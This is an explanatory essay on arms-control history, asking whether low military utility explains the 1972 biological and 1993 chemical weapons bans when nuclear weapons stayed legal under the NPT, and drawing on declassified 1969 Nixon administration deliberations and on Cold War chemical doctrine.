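# Military utility and total weapons bans: why chemical and biological weapons were outlawed, nuclear weapons were not, and where frontier AI fits

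## What do the treaties forbid, and what is military utility?

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances, biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins, and nuclear weapons release the energy of atomic nuclei. Governments often group the three as "weapons of mass destruction", but the law treats them differently. A 1972 convention forbids biological weapons to every state that joins, and a 1993 convention does the same for chemical weapons. The nuclear treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, the physicist Panofsky (1998) called it contradictory that by far the most destructive weapons remain legitimate, within limits, while the law forbids weapons of "more limited and problematic effectiveness".

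A common explanation for the contradiction is that great powers will accept the same ban as everyone else only on weapons they can do without. Part of this has become conventional wisdom. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, a plea for the organisation that polices the chemical ban, Erath (2026) mentions a "general view" that chemical weapons have "little military utility", although he opens by noting that they have killed thousands of people since 1993. To test the explanation, we need to know what each treaty requires of its parties and what it would mean for a state to be able to do without a weapon.

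### The four treaties

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the oldest of these treaties, bans its parties from fighting with poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare" but leaves them free to develop, make and store both. It had 146 parties as of April 2025, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the negotiations by Zanders (2025).

Even the promise not to use these weapons was conditional. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract that did not protect an enemy who had never signed, and that let one side answer with the same weapons once the other broke it. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France's reservation, which Fidler (2004) quotes in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, provided that the Protocol would "cease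 to be binding" towards any enemy whose forces or allies violated it. In effect, the Protocol banned first use and left stockpiles legal. Fidler argues that states wanted this because they relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off, and they thought the threat credible only if they could retaliate in kind.

Many states have since withdrawn their reservations. *Geneva Protocol*, a page by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), still lists the United States, China, India and Israel among the states that have them. The American reservation dates from 1975 and, according to a list on the reference site ProCon, covers only chemical weapons, whereas the Soviet and British reservations had no such limit. The United States had already given up its biological weapons by then, so it had none to retaliate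 with.

The Protocol came out of a dispute about equality. At a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. The same rule would have applied to every state, but, as Zanders recounts, delegates objected that it would leave gas in the hands of countries with a chemical industry and deny it to the rest. They also worried that the Soviet Union, a powerful state that had stayed away from the conference, would remain outside the agreement and put even the gas producers that obeyed it at risk. So the conference dropped the export ban and prohibited the use of gas instead.

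The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) explicitly sets different duties for two classes of state. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, a United Nations press release on the treaty's 2026 review. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) gives the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, "each nuclear-weapon State Party" must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party" must not receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires international safeguards only on the nuclear activities of non-nuclear-weapon states.

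Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. A state that first tests a device after that date cannot qualify. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Members may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised their supreme interests. In November 2026, after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, a senior Iranian lawmaker called withdrawal a national demand, according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV, but this was not a decision to withdraw.

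Article VI makes the arrangement look temporary, because it commits every party, including the five, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It requires negotiation but sets no deadline, and the five have lately resisted even negotiating. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference closed on 22 May, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, adds that the five had passages removed from the draft that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids these weapons to all its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

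The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 applies the same rules to every party. Each undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers equipment designed to deliver them in war. The test is purpose because nearly everything involved is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A vaccine laboratory, for example, needs live pathogens too. The BWC does not itself ban use. It reaffirms the Geneva Protocol, which does, and it permits defensive research, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reports 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria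 have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 goes further. Under its first article, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty Article I General Obligations*, each party agrees "never under any circumstances" to develop, possess, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. Each party must also destroy its existing stocks and weapons factories. The Arms Control Association lists 193 parties, as does *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), published by the treaty's secretariat, the OPCW. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

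The word "never" separates the two later conventions from the 1925 Protocol. Zanders points out that each state binds itself separately under the conventions, so one party's violation does not release the others. A state that joins therefore gives up the right to retaliate in kind, which the reservations to the Protocol had protected.

The BWC and the CWC are equal bans: treaties that forbid a weapon to all their parties on the same terms. The NPT is a two-tier treaty, which lets some named or defined parties keep a weapon and forbids it to the rest. The five nuclear-weapon states belong to all three. They accepted the common rule for germs and gas and wrote themselves an exception for nuclear weapons, and that is the pattern in need of an explanation. (The equality of the BWC has a limit, too. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the same five states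 can veto an investigation.)

### Five questions about a weapon

Military utility is what a weapon adds to a state's power to win or deter wars, beyond what its other weapons already give it. The second half of that definition does a lot of work. A weapon can be horrifying and still add little, if the state already owns something that does the job. Five questions break the idea down:

1. Does the weapon work?
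2. Can its user control the effects?
3. Can the enemy protect itself?
4. Is there a substitute, that is, another weapon or defence that does the same job well enough for the state to give this one up?
5. How much does the state gain if its rivals lack the weapon too?

This working breakdown draws mainly on Panofsky's comparison of the three weapons. Neither he nor Fidler uses this exact list.

Panofsky argues that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in military effectiveness. Nuclear explosives can multiply the explosive power of a military payload by up to a million, and planners can accurately predict their effects, even on hardened targets. Chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal by weight. Biological weapons might in theory match nuclear weapons by weight, but only if the attacker spreads them widely over exposed people, from spray tanks or many small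 munitions, in weather that keeps the germs alive. Test data were limited, so nobody could confidently predict the results of such an attack.

Control means both that a commander can predict what happens at the target and that the harm stays there. Germs do badly on both counts. Their effects take days to appear, and the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski warned the 1925 conference that belligerents would be "unable to restrict the action" of such weapons to a chosen area. Nuclear weapons have predictable effects at the target, but their harm spreads beyond it. Panofsky expected a large exchange to cover an entire region in lethal fallout. Spillover alone therefore cannot explain why great powers gave up chemical and biological weapons but kept nuclear ones.

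Panofsky illustrates the role of protection with an example from the Second World War. British air defences shot down about one attacking aircraft in ten, so a German unit was down to about a third of its strength after ten sorties (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35), and London survived. A single aircraft that got through with a large thermonuclear bomb would have destroyed most of the city. A defence that is good enough against ordinary bombs is therefore hopeless against nuclear ones. Masks and protective clothing can be quite effective against gas and germs, though troops fight worse in masks, and vaccines can help if the defender knows the strain. The attacker cannot judge beforehand how well these defences will work, and Panofsky thought no commander would have confidence in such a weapon.

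Whether a weapon has a substitute varies by state, so its military utility does too. The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons, so it has to deter their use with superior conventional forces or a nuclear threat, and it has both. A poor state facing a stronger neighbour may have neither, and a stock of nerve gas could be very useful to it. The explanation being tested here concerns great powers, so their circumstances matter most.

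The question about rivals concerns the ban more than the weapon. Panofsky calls nuclear weapons the "great equalizer" because they narrow the gap between weak states and strong ones. For this reason alone, the United States, which has the best conventional forces in the world, would favor a nuclear ban that applied equally to every country, itself included. But the NPT is better for the five, because they keep their nuclear weapons while most potential rivals go without. A great power has reason to settle for an equal ban when it cannot get an unequal one, or when keeping the weapon is not worth the trouble. An unequal ban also needs the consent of states without the weapon. The states without gas balked at such a ban in 1925, but most states without nuclear weapons eventually accepted the NPT in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and the promise in Article VI.

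All five answers are judgments, and governments can disagree about them. Fidler notes that in the early 1970s the United States ended its offensive germ programme while the Soviet Union accelerated its own, though both had signed the same convention. So if utility explains a treaty, it is the utility a government saw at the time. Inferring that governments didn't need a weapon because they banned it makes the explanation true by definition. Hindsight may also colour later accounts such as Panofsky's, which was written a year after the chemical ban took effect. Fidler says international law helps shape how useful a weapon looks, so a low opinion of a weapon may partly be the result of a ban. The best evidence is what officials and officers wrote, and what they spent, before they gave the weapon up.

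### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that low utility is necessary for an equal ban. As long as the great powers value a weapon highly, they will not accept a treaty that bans it for them on the same terms as for everyone else. The weak form is that low utility makes an equal ban more likely, though other causes might matter as much and a useful weapon might occasionally be banned. Neither form implies that low utility is sufficient, so a useless weapon that remains legal because nobody bothered to ban it would not refute the strong form.

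The strong form could be refuted by a single clear case of great powers accepting an equal ban on a weapon that their own armed forces rated as effective and hard to replace. Whether the Soviet germ programme is such a case depends on what "accepting" means. If signing and ratifying are enough, the Soviet Union accepted an equal ban on a weapon it evidently wanted, which seriously weakens the strong form. If accepting means giving the weapon up, the case fits the strong form rather well, since the state that wanted the weapon kept it. The second reading seems fairer, because the explanation was always about what states can do without. But it makes the claim less about which treaties get written than about which ones great powers obey, and secret programmes make obedience hard to observe.

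The weak form is harder to refute, because a single exception is not enough. It would be undermined by evidence that governments held on to weapons they had come to think useless as firmly as to those they valued, or by records showing that military value hardly figured in their decisions and that moral revulsion, or the ease of checking on other states, mattered more. Three kinds of weapon are too few for a statistical test, and the pattern of two bans and one exception fits other explanations about as well. For example, gas and germs may carry a stronger taboo than nuclear weapons, meaning a shared belief that using them is wrong in itself whatever their military value. The case therefore has to rest mostly on the record of particular decisions, especially those in which a great power gave up a weapon before any treaty required it to, as the United States did with germ weapons in 1969.

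## Why did the United States give up biological weapons in 1969?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and dispose of its stocks. No treaty required this, and the United States had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but never ratified it. The government has since released many of the minutes and option papers behind the decision.

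### The arsenal and its purpose

The army's lethal germs were the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, a disease of rabbits and rodents that can kill people who inhale the bacteria. The arsenal also included incapacitating agents, intended to make people too ill to fight without killing many of them, and plant diseases such as wheat rust for destroying crops. *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes of a planning session on 30 October 1969, records a description of one incapacitating agent by Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services). He said the agent took two to four days to cause a high fever, which lasted a week or ten days. He acknowledged that it might kill some children, elderly people and people who were already ill.

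The United States had few biological weapons to give up. The fullest inventory is in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, an options paper finished on 10 November. The military kept no large stock of powdered germs for use against people and had only eight aircraft spray devices. It had approved a germ warhead for the Sergeant missile but never produced it in quantity. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints minutes in which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, measured the stockpile in "pounds, not tons". He cannot have been including wheat rust, since the army had been replacing about 16 tons of it a year. The whole biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, compared with $172 million for the chemical programme, which included tear gas, herbicides and protective equipment.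 The army also owned about 30,000 tons of lethal gas.

Nobody had settled what biological weapons were for. In a top-secret summary, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, classed the lethal ones as "purely anti-population weapons" for an all-out war. Crop diseases were also meant for all-out war, to starve the enemy and ruin its economy. Agents meant to incapacitate rather than kill had a more ordinary military use. Planners imagined spraying an island before an invasion so that the defenders would be sick with fever when the troops landed.

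A 1959 national policy allowed the president to order the use of biological or chemical weapons whenever that would make the armed forces more effective. The government withdrew the policy in January 1963 without a comprehensive replacement. By 1969 the United States had renounced the first use of lethal biological weapons but kept the option of using incapacitants first.

### The review begins

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of the chemical and biological weapons programmes on 30 April 1969. In *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a collection of declassified papers, Wampler (2001) notes that Laird's stated reason was political, as he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, agreed. On 28 May he issued the National Security Council's *National Security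 Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59), which ordered a study of the threat, current American policy and the alternatives. The study would also cover how useful the weapons were, how the military would use them and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol.

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, finished its own study that summer. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He also urged the White House to publicise the decision widely, because he thought years of muddled policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

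The scientists' first objection was that germs take days to make anyone ill, which makes them useless in most battles and even less suitable for retaliation. DuBridge thought that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and that retaliation might take two more. The scientists also doubted that the weapons would work reliably in the field, where wind, temperature, humidity and terrain affect a cloud of germs. Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, told the October meeting that the government had little data on how well the weapons would work, even against an island.

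The area of effect was uncertain too. A small quantity could infect hundreds of square miles, and some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected. Most germs die in storage, so the army had to keep replacing its stocks. Anthrax spores, by contrast, can survive in soil for decades, so an attacker who used them might not be able to occupy the ground safely. Finally, the scientists thought biological weapons were redundant for a country whose nuclear weapons could already destroy an enemy's population immediately.

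Some of these objections are stronger than others. Short shelf life was hardly a reason to disarm, since replacing old stocks cost only $1.5 million a year, more than half of it for wheat rust. Delay and unreliability are more serious, but they would matter less to a state that planned a surprise attack on cities and did not mind waiting. Redundancy, unlike the other objections, depends on what other weapons a state has.

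### The military's answer

The Pentagon was late with its contribution to the study. The State Department's official document list, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, includes two September complaints about the delay, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. The Pentagon eventually produced two papers that contradicted each other. The Joint Chiefs considered germ weapons reliable and controllable and wanted to keep the full capability. Laird's civilian staff recommended research for defence only.

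Field trials supported the Joint Chiefs' position. In the mid-1960s the military sprayed live tularemia and Q fever germs from aircraft over the Pacific, upwind of vessels carrying caged monkeys. Such trials showed that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, set this evidence against the official reasons for giving them up. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, he observed that Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist whom Wampler quotes, describes other tests inside the United States, in which soldiers volunteered to breathe Q fever in the Utah desert and testers dropped light bulbs full of harmless stand-in germs in the New York subway. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency told the October meeting that experiments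 had shown germs would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building.

A footnote in the options paper supported the Joint Chiefs' position, although most of the paper's readers wanted to end the programme. In it, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that germ weapons needed large safety zones, but that tests so far showed users could control them except in a strategic attack. Strategic attack was the main use anyone had found for the lethal germs, but the footnote is still hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that the weapons were uncontrollable.

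The scientists and the Joint Chiefs could both be right, because they were mostly answering different questions. The Joint Chiefs had the stronger case on whether germs could kill large numbers of people, and trials at sea could test this by measuring how far a cloud travelled and how many monkeys it killed. The scientists had the stronger case on retaliation, which was supposed to be the reason for having the weapons. The trials couldn't show whether a government would recognise an attack on its own cities in time, work out who was responsible, or gain anything from making the enemy's population ill a month later.

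### From October to the decision

Kissinger chaired the October meeting and pressed Vannoy on what germs would add. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said he could imagine using them first in some circumstances, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought the United States would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would then need germs. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction was desired, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe. According to the National Security Council minutes, Vannoy answered that "the population could be prepared".

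The revised options paper of 10 November listed arguments for and against keeping lethal biological weapons. They might help deter others from using theirs, and they cost very little to keep as a hedge against technological surprise. Without a production plant, the country could not rebuild the capability in the warning time it was likely to have. On the other side, nobody could be certain what area the weapons would affect, deterrence did not seem to require them, and owning them would limit the country's freedom to support arms control.

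The arguments for and against incapacitating biological agents were listed separately. These agents might prepare the way for a landing or disrupt an enemy's rear, perhaps more humanely than high explosive, and the military had no chemical incapacitant that worked well. But biological incapacitants had doubtful value for deterrence or retaliation. Most countries, including most American allies, would regard their first use as illegal, and an enemy under attack might not distinguish them from lethal agents.

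The practical alternative was to keep only research. This raised a problem that still troubles arms controllers, because scientists need to know something about how to make a germ weapon in order to build defences against it. Vannoy had even said that purely defensive research was pointless. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group accepted that defensive work involved some offensive research but thought the two kinds of programme could be told apart. An offensive programme would emphasise mass production and new weapons, while a defensive one would concentrate on basic research, warning devices, vaccines and treatment.

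Kissinger recommended the defensive programme to Nixon and reported that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it. The evening before the final meeting, Laird had told Kissinger by telephone that people could support biological research, but that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone".

The National Security Council met on the afternoon of 18 November. Nixon opened by calling the topic a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Wheeler then made the military's case, which rested mainly on deterrence. He said the germ plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen if the government closed it. Without germ weapons of its own, the United States would have to answer a germ attack with a massive conventional or nuclear attack, and a nuclear answer might lead to further escalation.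 He said that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe.

DuBridge questioned the value of retaliating with a weapon that took weeks to work. Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality. Kissinger said the incapacitants would be "lethal to anyone without two nurses". According to the minutes that Mauroni reprints, Wheeler soon conceded that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and would like a minimal research programme "pointed to defense". That was close to what everyone else wanted, and William Rogers, the Secretary of State, remarked that there was "not really much disagreement".

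Much of the remaining discussion was about gas, tear gas and publicity. Nixon asked for a positive statement that would present the decision as an example of leadership that kept national security in mind.

A week later the White House issued the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969), which renounced lethal and incapacitating germs, confined the programme to defensive research and required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. It still allowed research into offensive aspects of germs where needed to develop a defence. For gas, it renounced only first use and kept a stockpile for retaliation, because Laird and the Joint Chiefs believed that deterring a Soviet gas attack required one.

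Nixon publicly said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. That warning fits smallpox or plague much better than the two main lethal germs in the US arsenal, which cause tularemia and anthrax. Tularemia does not spread from person to person, and inhaled anthrax normally doesn't either.

### The toxin decision

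The announcement left out toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. Reports by the UN Secretary-General and the World Health Organization had classed toxins as chemicals, and if they were chemicals, the army could keep them. Within weeks the press had noticed that government departments disagreed about them, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered a second study.

According to Wampler, the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which causes lethal paralysis, and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that incapacitates people with something like severe food poisoning. It also included tiny quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom for research. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth developing further.

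Toxins are a useful check on the reasons that officials had given in November. They are not alive, so they can't cause an epidemic, and many work within hours. Several of the objections to germs therefore applied weakly or not at all. Michael Guhin, one of Kissinger's staff, advised him that the government should decide according to how useful toxins were compared with other chemical weapons, and whether stockpiling them contributed to national security. There was also the matter of appearances. The army made its bacterial toxins by growing bacteria, so a country that went on producing them would need a plant much like the one it had just promised to give up. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons for years, circulated a paper on the question that January, which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists as *What Policy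 for Toxins?*

Nixon's November 1969 announcement did not cover toxins, even though the army had little need of them. He renounced them in February 1970, when keeping them threatened to spoil a decision that had brought the administration considerable credit.

Over the next three years the United States destroyed nearly all of its stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax. Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order.

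### Protest, advocacy and the British draft

Some of the other pressures in 1969 explain the timing better than military utility does. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which drew criticism at home and abroad. In March 1968, thousands of sheep had died near Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, after a nerve gas trial. More accidents and a dispute over moving chemical weapons around the country followed, and Congress was losing patience. On 19 November, the day after the council met, a new law restricted the testing, transport, purchase and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological agents, according to the government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

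Almost all of this anger was about chemical weapons. The sheep died of nerve gas, and nobody was using biological weapons in Vietnam. If protest had determined the choice, we would expect Nixon to have given up gas. Instead he kept it, along with tear gas and herbicides, and gave up biological weapons, which had caused much less of the anger. Laird had complained for months that the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" lumped two unlike programmes together, and that people who opposed one came to oppose the other. Giving up biological weapons may well have been a way to protect gas. Although the public tended to condemn both weapons together, the military wanted gas much more, and that was the main difference between them inside the government. Their different fates are the best evidence in the files that military utility explains the decision, although gas had also been used repeatedly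 in war, which gave officials a more concrete threat to deter.

Meselson's influence is harder to measure. He had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard and had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against germ warfare. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says the two men resumed contact after a chance meeting at an airport. Meselson gave Kissinger studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and of limited use to the United States. Kissinger's sceptical questions in October suggest that he had absorbed the argument, but DuBridge's panel and Laird's civilians were arguing for the same conclusion from inside the government. Because Meselson argued for a ban on grounds of utility, his success doesn't count against the utility explanation, though it does show that a government's estimate of a weapon can depend on who explains the weapon to officials.

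Moral objections hardly appear in the minutes. In October, Kissinger asked whether moral concerns would keep the United States from using biological weapons first even if it could hide having done so. Spiers replied by describing the circumstances in which it might use them.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty that the administration could join. The draft, presented to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 10 July 1969, would ban making, possessing or using biological weapons in any circumstances, as well as research aimed at producing them for hostile purposes. A revised version of 26 August provided for United Nations investigations of complaints but not for routine inspections. Many delegations disliked the proposal because it left chemical weapons for later.

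American officials became interested in the draft mainly once they were moving toward giving up biological weapons themselves. Spiers called it low priority. Kissinger's paper to Nixon advised supporting the draft only in principle, and noted that nobody favoured accepting it as it stood. In November the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group argued for it on the grounds that if the United States was going to give up lethal biological agents anyway, it had an interest in getting other countries to promise the same.

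### From the American decision to the 1972 convention

The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. In September 1969 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, submitted a rival draft to the UN General Assembly on behalf of the Soviet Union, most of its Warsaw Pact allies and Mongolia. It would have banned the development, production and stockpiling of chemical and biological weapons together, and would have left each country to police itself. Most members of the Geneva conference also wanted to address the two together, because they feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would weaken the pressure to act on chemical weapons.

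The United States would not accept a combined ban on chemical and biological weapons, since it had just decided to keep its gas. The talks were deadlocked over this for more than a year, until the Soviet Union and its allies gave way on 30 March 1971 and submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. It is difficult to establish from American files why the Soviet Union changed its position. The superpowers then agreed on a ban on biological weapons that left out chemical weapons, which at least one of them openly insisted on keeping.

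In August 1971 the two governments submitted identical drafts, and the General Assembly commended the finished text in December. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Countries that had wanted a chemical ban got a promise in Article IX to continue negotiating one. The final text dropped the British draft's bans on use and on hostile research.

The treaty also had no inspectors. Vannoy had told the October meeting that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether another country could produce germ weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Normally this would have been a serious obstacle for Washington, but it mattered much less once the country had disarmed on its own. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had pointed out that if the United States confined itself to research, cheating by others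 would endanger it no more under a treaty than without one. The drawback of this reasoning is that the United States accepted a treaty it could not enforce, partly because it did not much mind being cheated, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty.

### Useless, or unnecessary to a nuclear power?

In his review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker suggested that the official message that germ weapons had little military utility was deliberately misleading. The United States might have wanted to send such a message because it had a huge lead in nuclear weapons, which were expensive and hard to build, and had nothing to gain from advertising a cheap alternative. When Kissinger asked whether countries could build a germ weapon before a nuclear one, everybody at the October meeting agreed that they could. Much of the technology was in the open literature, and a state with even a modest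 modern industry could adapt a pharmaceutical plant and make a crude weapon without spending much.

The secret papers support part of this suspicion. Officials did hold a low opinion of the weapons. The staff of the National Security Council wrote that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility", and they had no reason to mislead Kissinger in a document that no foreign government was supposed to see. But one of their three reasons was that germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange. Nixon's written statement did not mention nuclear weapons and gave only reasons that would apply to any country, such as unpredictability and epidemics. A government without nuclear weapons might have concluded that germs would be no use to it either, which doesn't follow. The public explanation was misleading in that respect, though the files released so far do not show a plan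 to mislead.

Vannoy came close to saying as much in October, when he argued for keeping the weapons. He said that if a strict agreement limited nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological weapons capability with nothing to match it. By his reasoning, biological weapons would become more valuable as nuclear weapons became scarcer. According to the minutes, nobody at the meeting disputed this, but the participants did not expect to give up their nuclear weapons.

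The files show that germ weapons could probably kill a great many civilians, so they were not useless, but they were poor for retaliation and for most battles and added little to what a nuclear power already had. Consistent with this, the Pentagon had cut annual spending on biological research and development from a peak of $39 million in fiscal year 1964 to about $30 million before Nixon made his decision.

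This fits even the strong form of the claim. The Joint Chiefs come closest to a counterexample, because they thought the weapons were effective and a ban followed anyway. But Wheeler himself named the substitutes, a massive conventional or nuclear response. He disliked the risk of escalation, but not enough to insist on keeping biological weapons.

Low military utility does not by itself explain why Nixon acted, however, because the programme was cheap and governments keep many cheap things they don't need. The council's staff judged that a full capability would do "unacceptable" political damage with no military advantage to offset it, and both considerations mattered. Protest made the arsenal a political liability in 1969, and Nixon won a reputation as a peacemaker by giving up a weapon that his own generals would barely defend. Wampler relates that the day after the announcement, Nixon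 had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

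## Why did chemical weapons lose their military value?

Nixon kept chemical weapons when he gave up biological ones, and the convention banning chemical weapons came more than twenty years after the biological one. The ban took longer mainly because the armed forces wanted gas to deter a Soviet gas attack in Europe and, if deterrence failed, to respond to one without using nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether gas still had that use by the time governments agreed on a ban. The Pentagon was still planning to buy new chemical weapons in November 1989, after President George H. W. Bush had promised to give up most of the old ones.

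### Gas in the two world wars

Germany launched the first large gas attack of the First World War in 1915, and its enemies soon copied it. The geneticist Lederberg (1972) calculated in *The Control of Chemical and Biological Weapons* that in 1918 gas made up more than 20 percent of artillery munitions and caused 15 percent of combat casualties, but only 1.4 percent of deaths. On those figures, a gas casualty was about a tenth as likely to die as the average casualty. The low death rate was largely due to masks and to the use of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and can temporarily blind people but kills relatively few of them. Both sides still planned to use much more gas, as fast as their factories could make it.

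Europe's armies expected gas again in the Second World War, yet neither side used it on European battlefields. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense under Nixon and Ford, told senators in 1997 that Germany held back because it feared devastating retaliation by the Western Allies, and that neither humanity nor the Geneva Protocol had anything to do with it (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Germany had large stocks of nerve gas, a weapon the Allies lacked, and the Allies discovered these stocks only after Hitler's defeat. But the Allies had older gases and controlled the air. Lederberg thought that their air superiority deterred Germany and also left the Allies with little need for gas, because they could destroy German industry with high explosive.

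Historians also point to unpreparedness. Armies had never fully worked gas into their plans for a fast-moving war, and no government could be sure that its own troops and cities would withstand retaliation. Schlesinger, by contrast, thought the European powers had prepared carefully. The two accounts are still compatible, because a country short of masks and shelters has more reason to fear retaliation.

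The exceptions support the retaliation account. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1936, and there are many reports that Japan used gas in China between 1937 and 1945. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, concluded from such cases that chemical weapons are used only against weak and unprotected forces that cannot retaliate. If that is right, gas was most useful against defenceless forces, and its main use between well-armed states was to deter the other side from using it.

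### What gas was for in the Cold War

Both sides in the Cold War captured German nerve gas and then built up stocks of their own. Nerve agents can kill within a few minutes in very small doses. American planners were mostly thinking of a Soviet attack on West Germany. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on CW–BW*, a summary for the October 1969 meeting on chemical and biological weapons, described nerve agents as battlefield weapons that work very quickly, though an army has to deliver large quantities of them. Protection against them requires cumbersome clothing as well as a mask.

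Much of the military value of gas came from making troops who expected it fight in masks and suits, which made them slower and clumsier. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense under Ronald Reagan, had trained soldiers in protective equipment during the Second World War, and he told the Senate in 1997 that the equipment was extremely difficult to operate in. An army that used gas against an enemy that had no gas could impose this handicap on the enemy while largely avoiding it itself. Persistent agents, which linger on the ground and on equipment, could also slow work at airfields and ports far behind the front.

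But if the enemy could reply with gas, both armies would have to wear protective suits, and the attacker would gain little beyond the casualties from the first surprise attack. A Soviet commander who foresaw this would have less reason to start using gas. American doctrine therefore valued gas mainly as a way to offset the advantage the other side would get from using it.

The same reasoning explains why Laird and the Joint Chiefs kept chemical weapons in 1969 while giving up germ weapons. Gas, unlike germs, would take effect during the battle. The council's staff knew of no country that considered germ weapons important to its security, but officials generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were better than American ones, in both attack and defence. Also, without gas, a president whose troops were attacked with it could only step up the conventional war or use nuclear weapons.

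The staff saw weaknesses in this case. An army that started a gas war would probably put its own troops in protective suits first, so American retaliation might not slow it much more. Nobody had properly explained why a war in Europe would involve gas but stop short of nuclear weapons, or what gas would add once nuclear weapons were in use. Opponents of the stockpile argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that the nuclear threat might be more believable if the United States had no gas to use instead.

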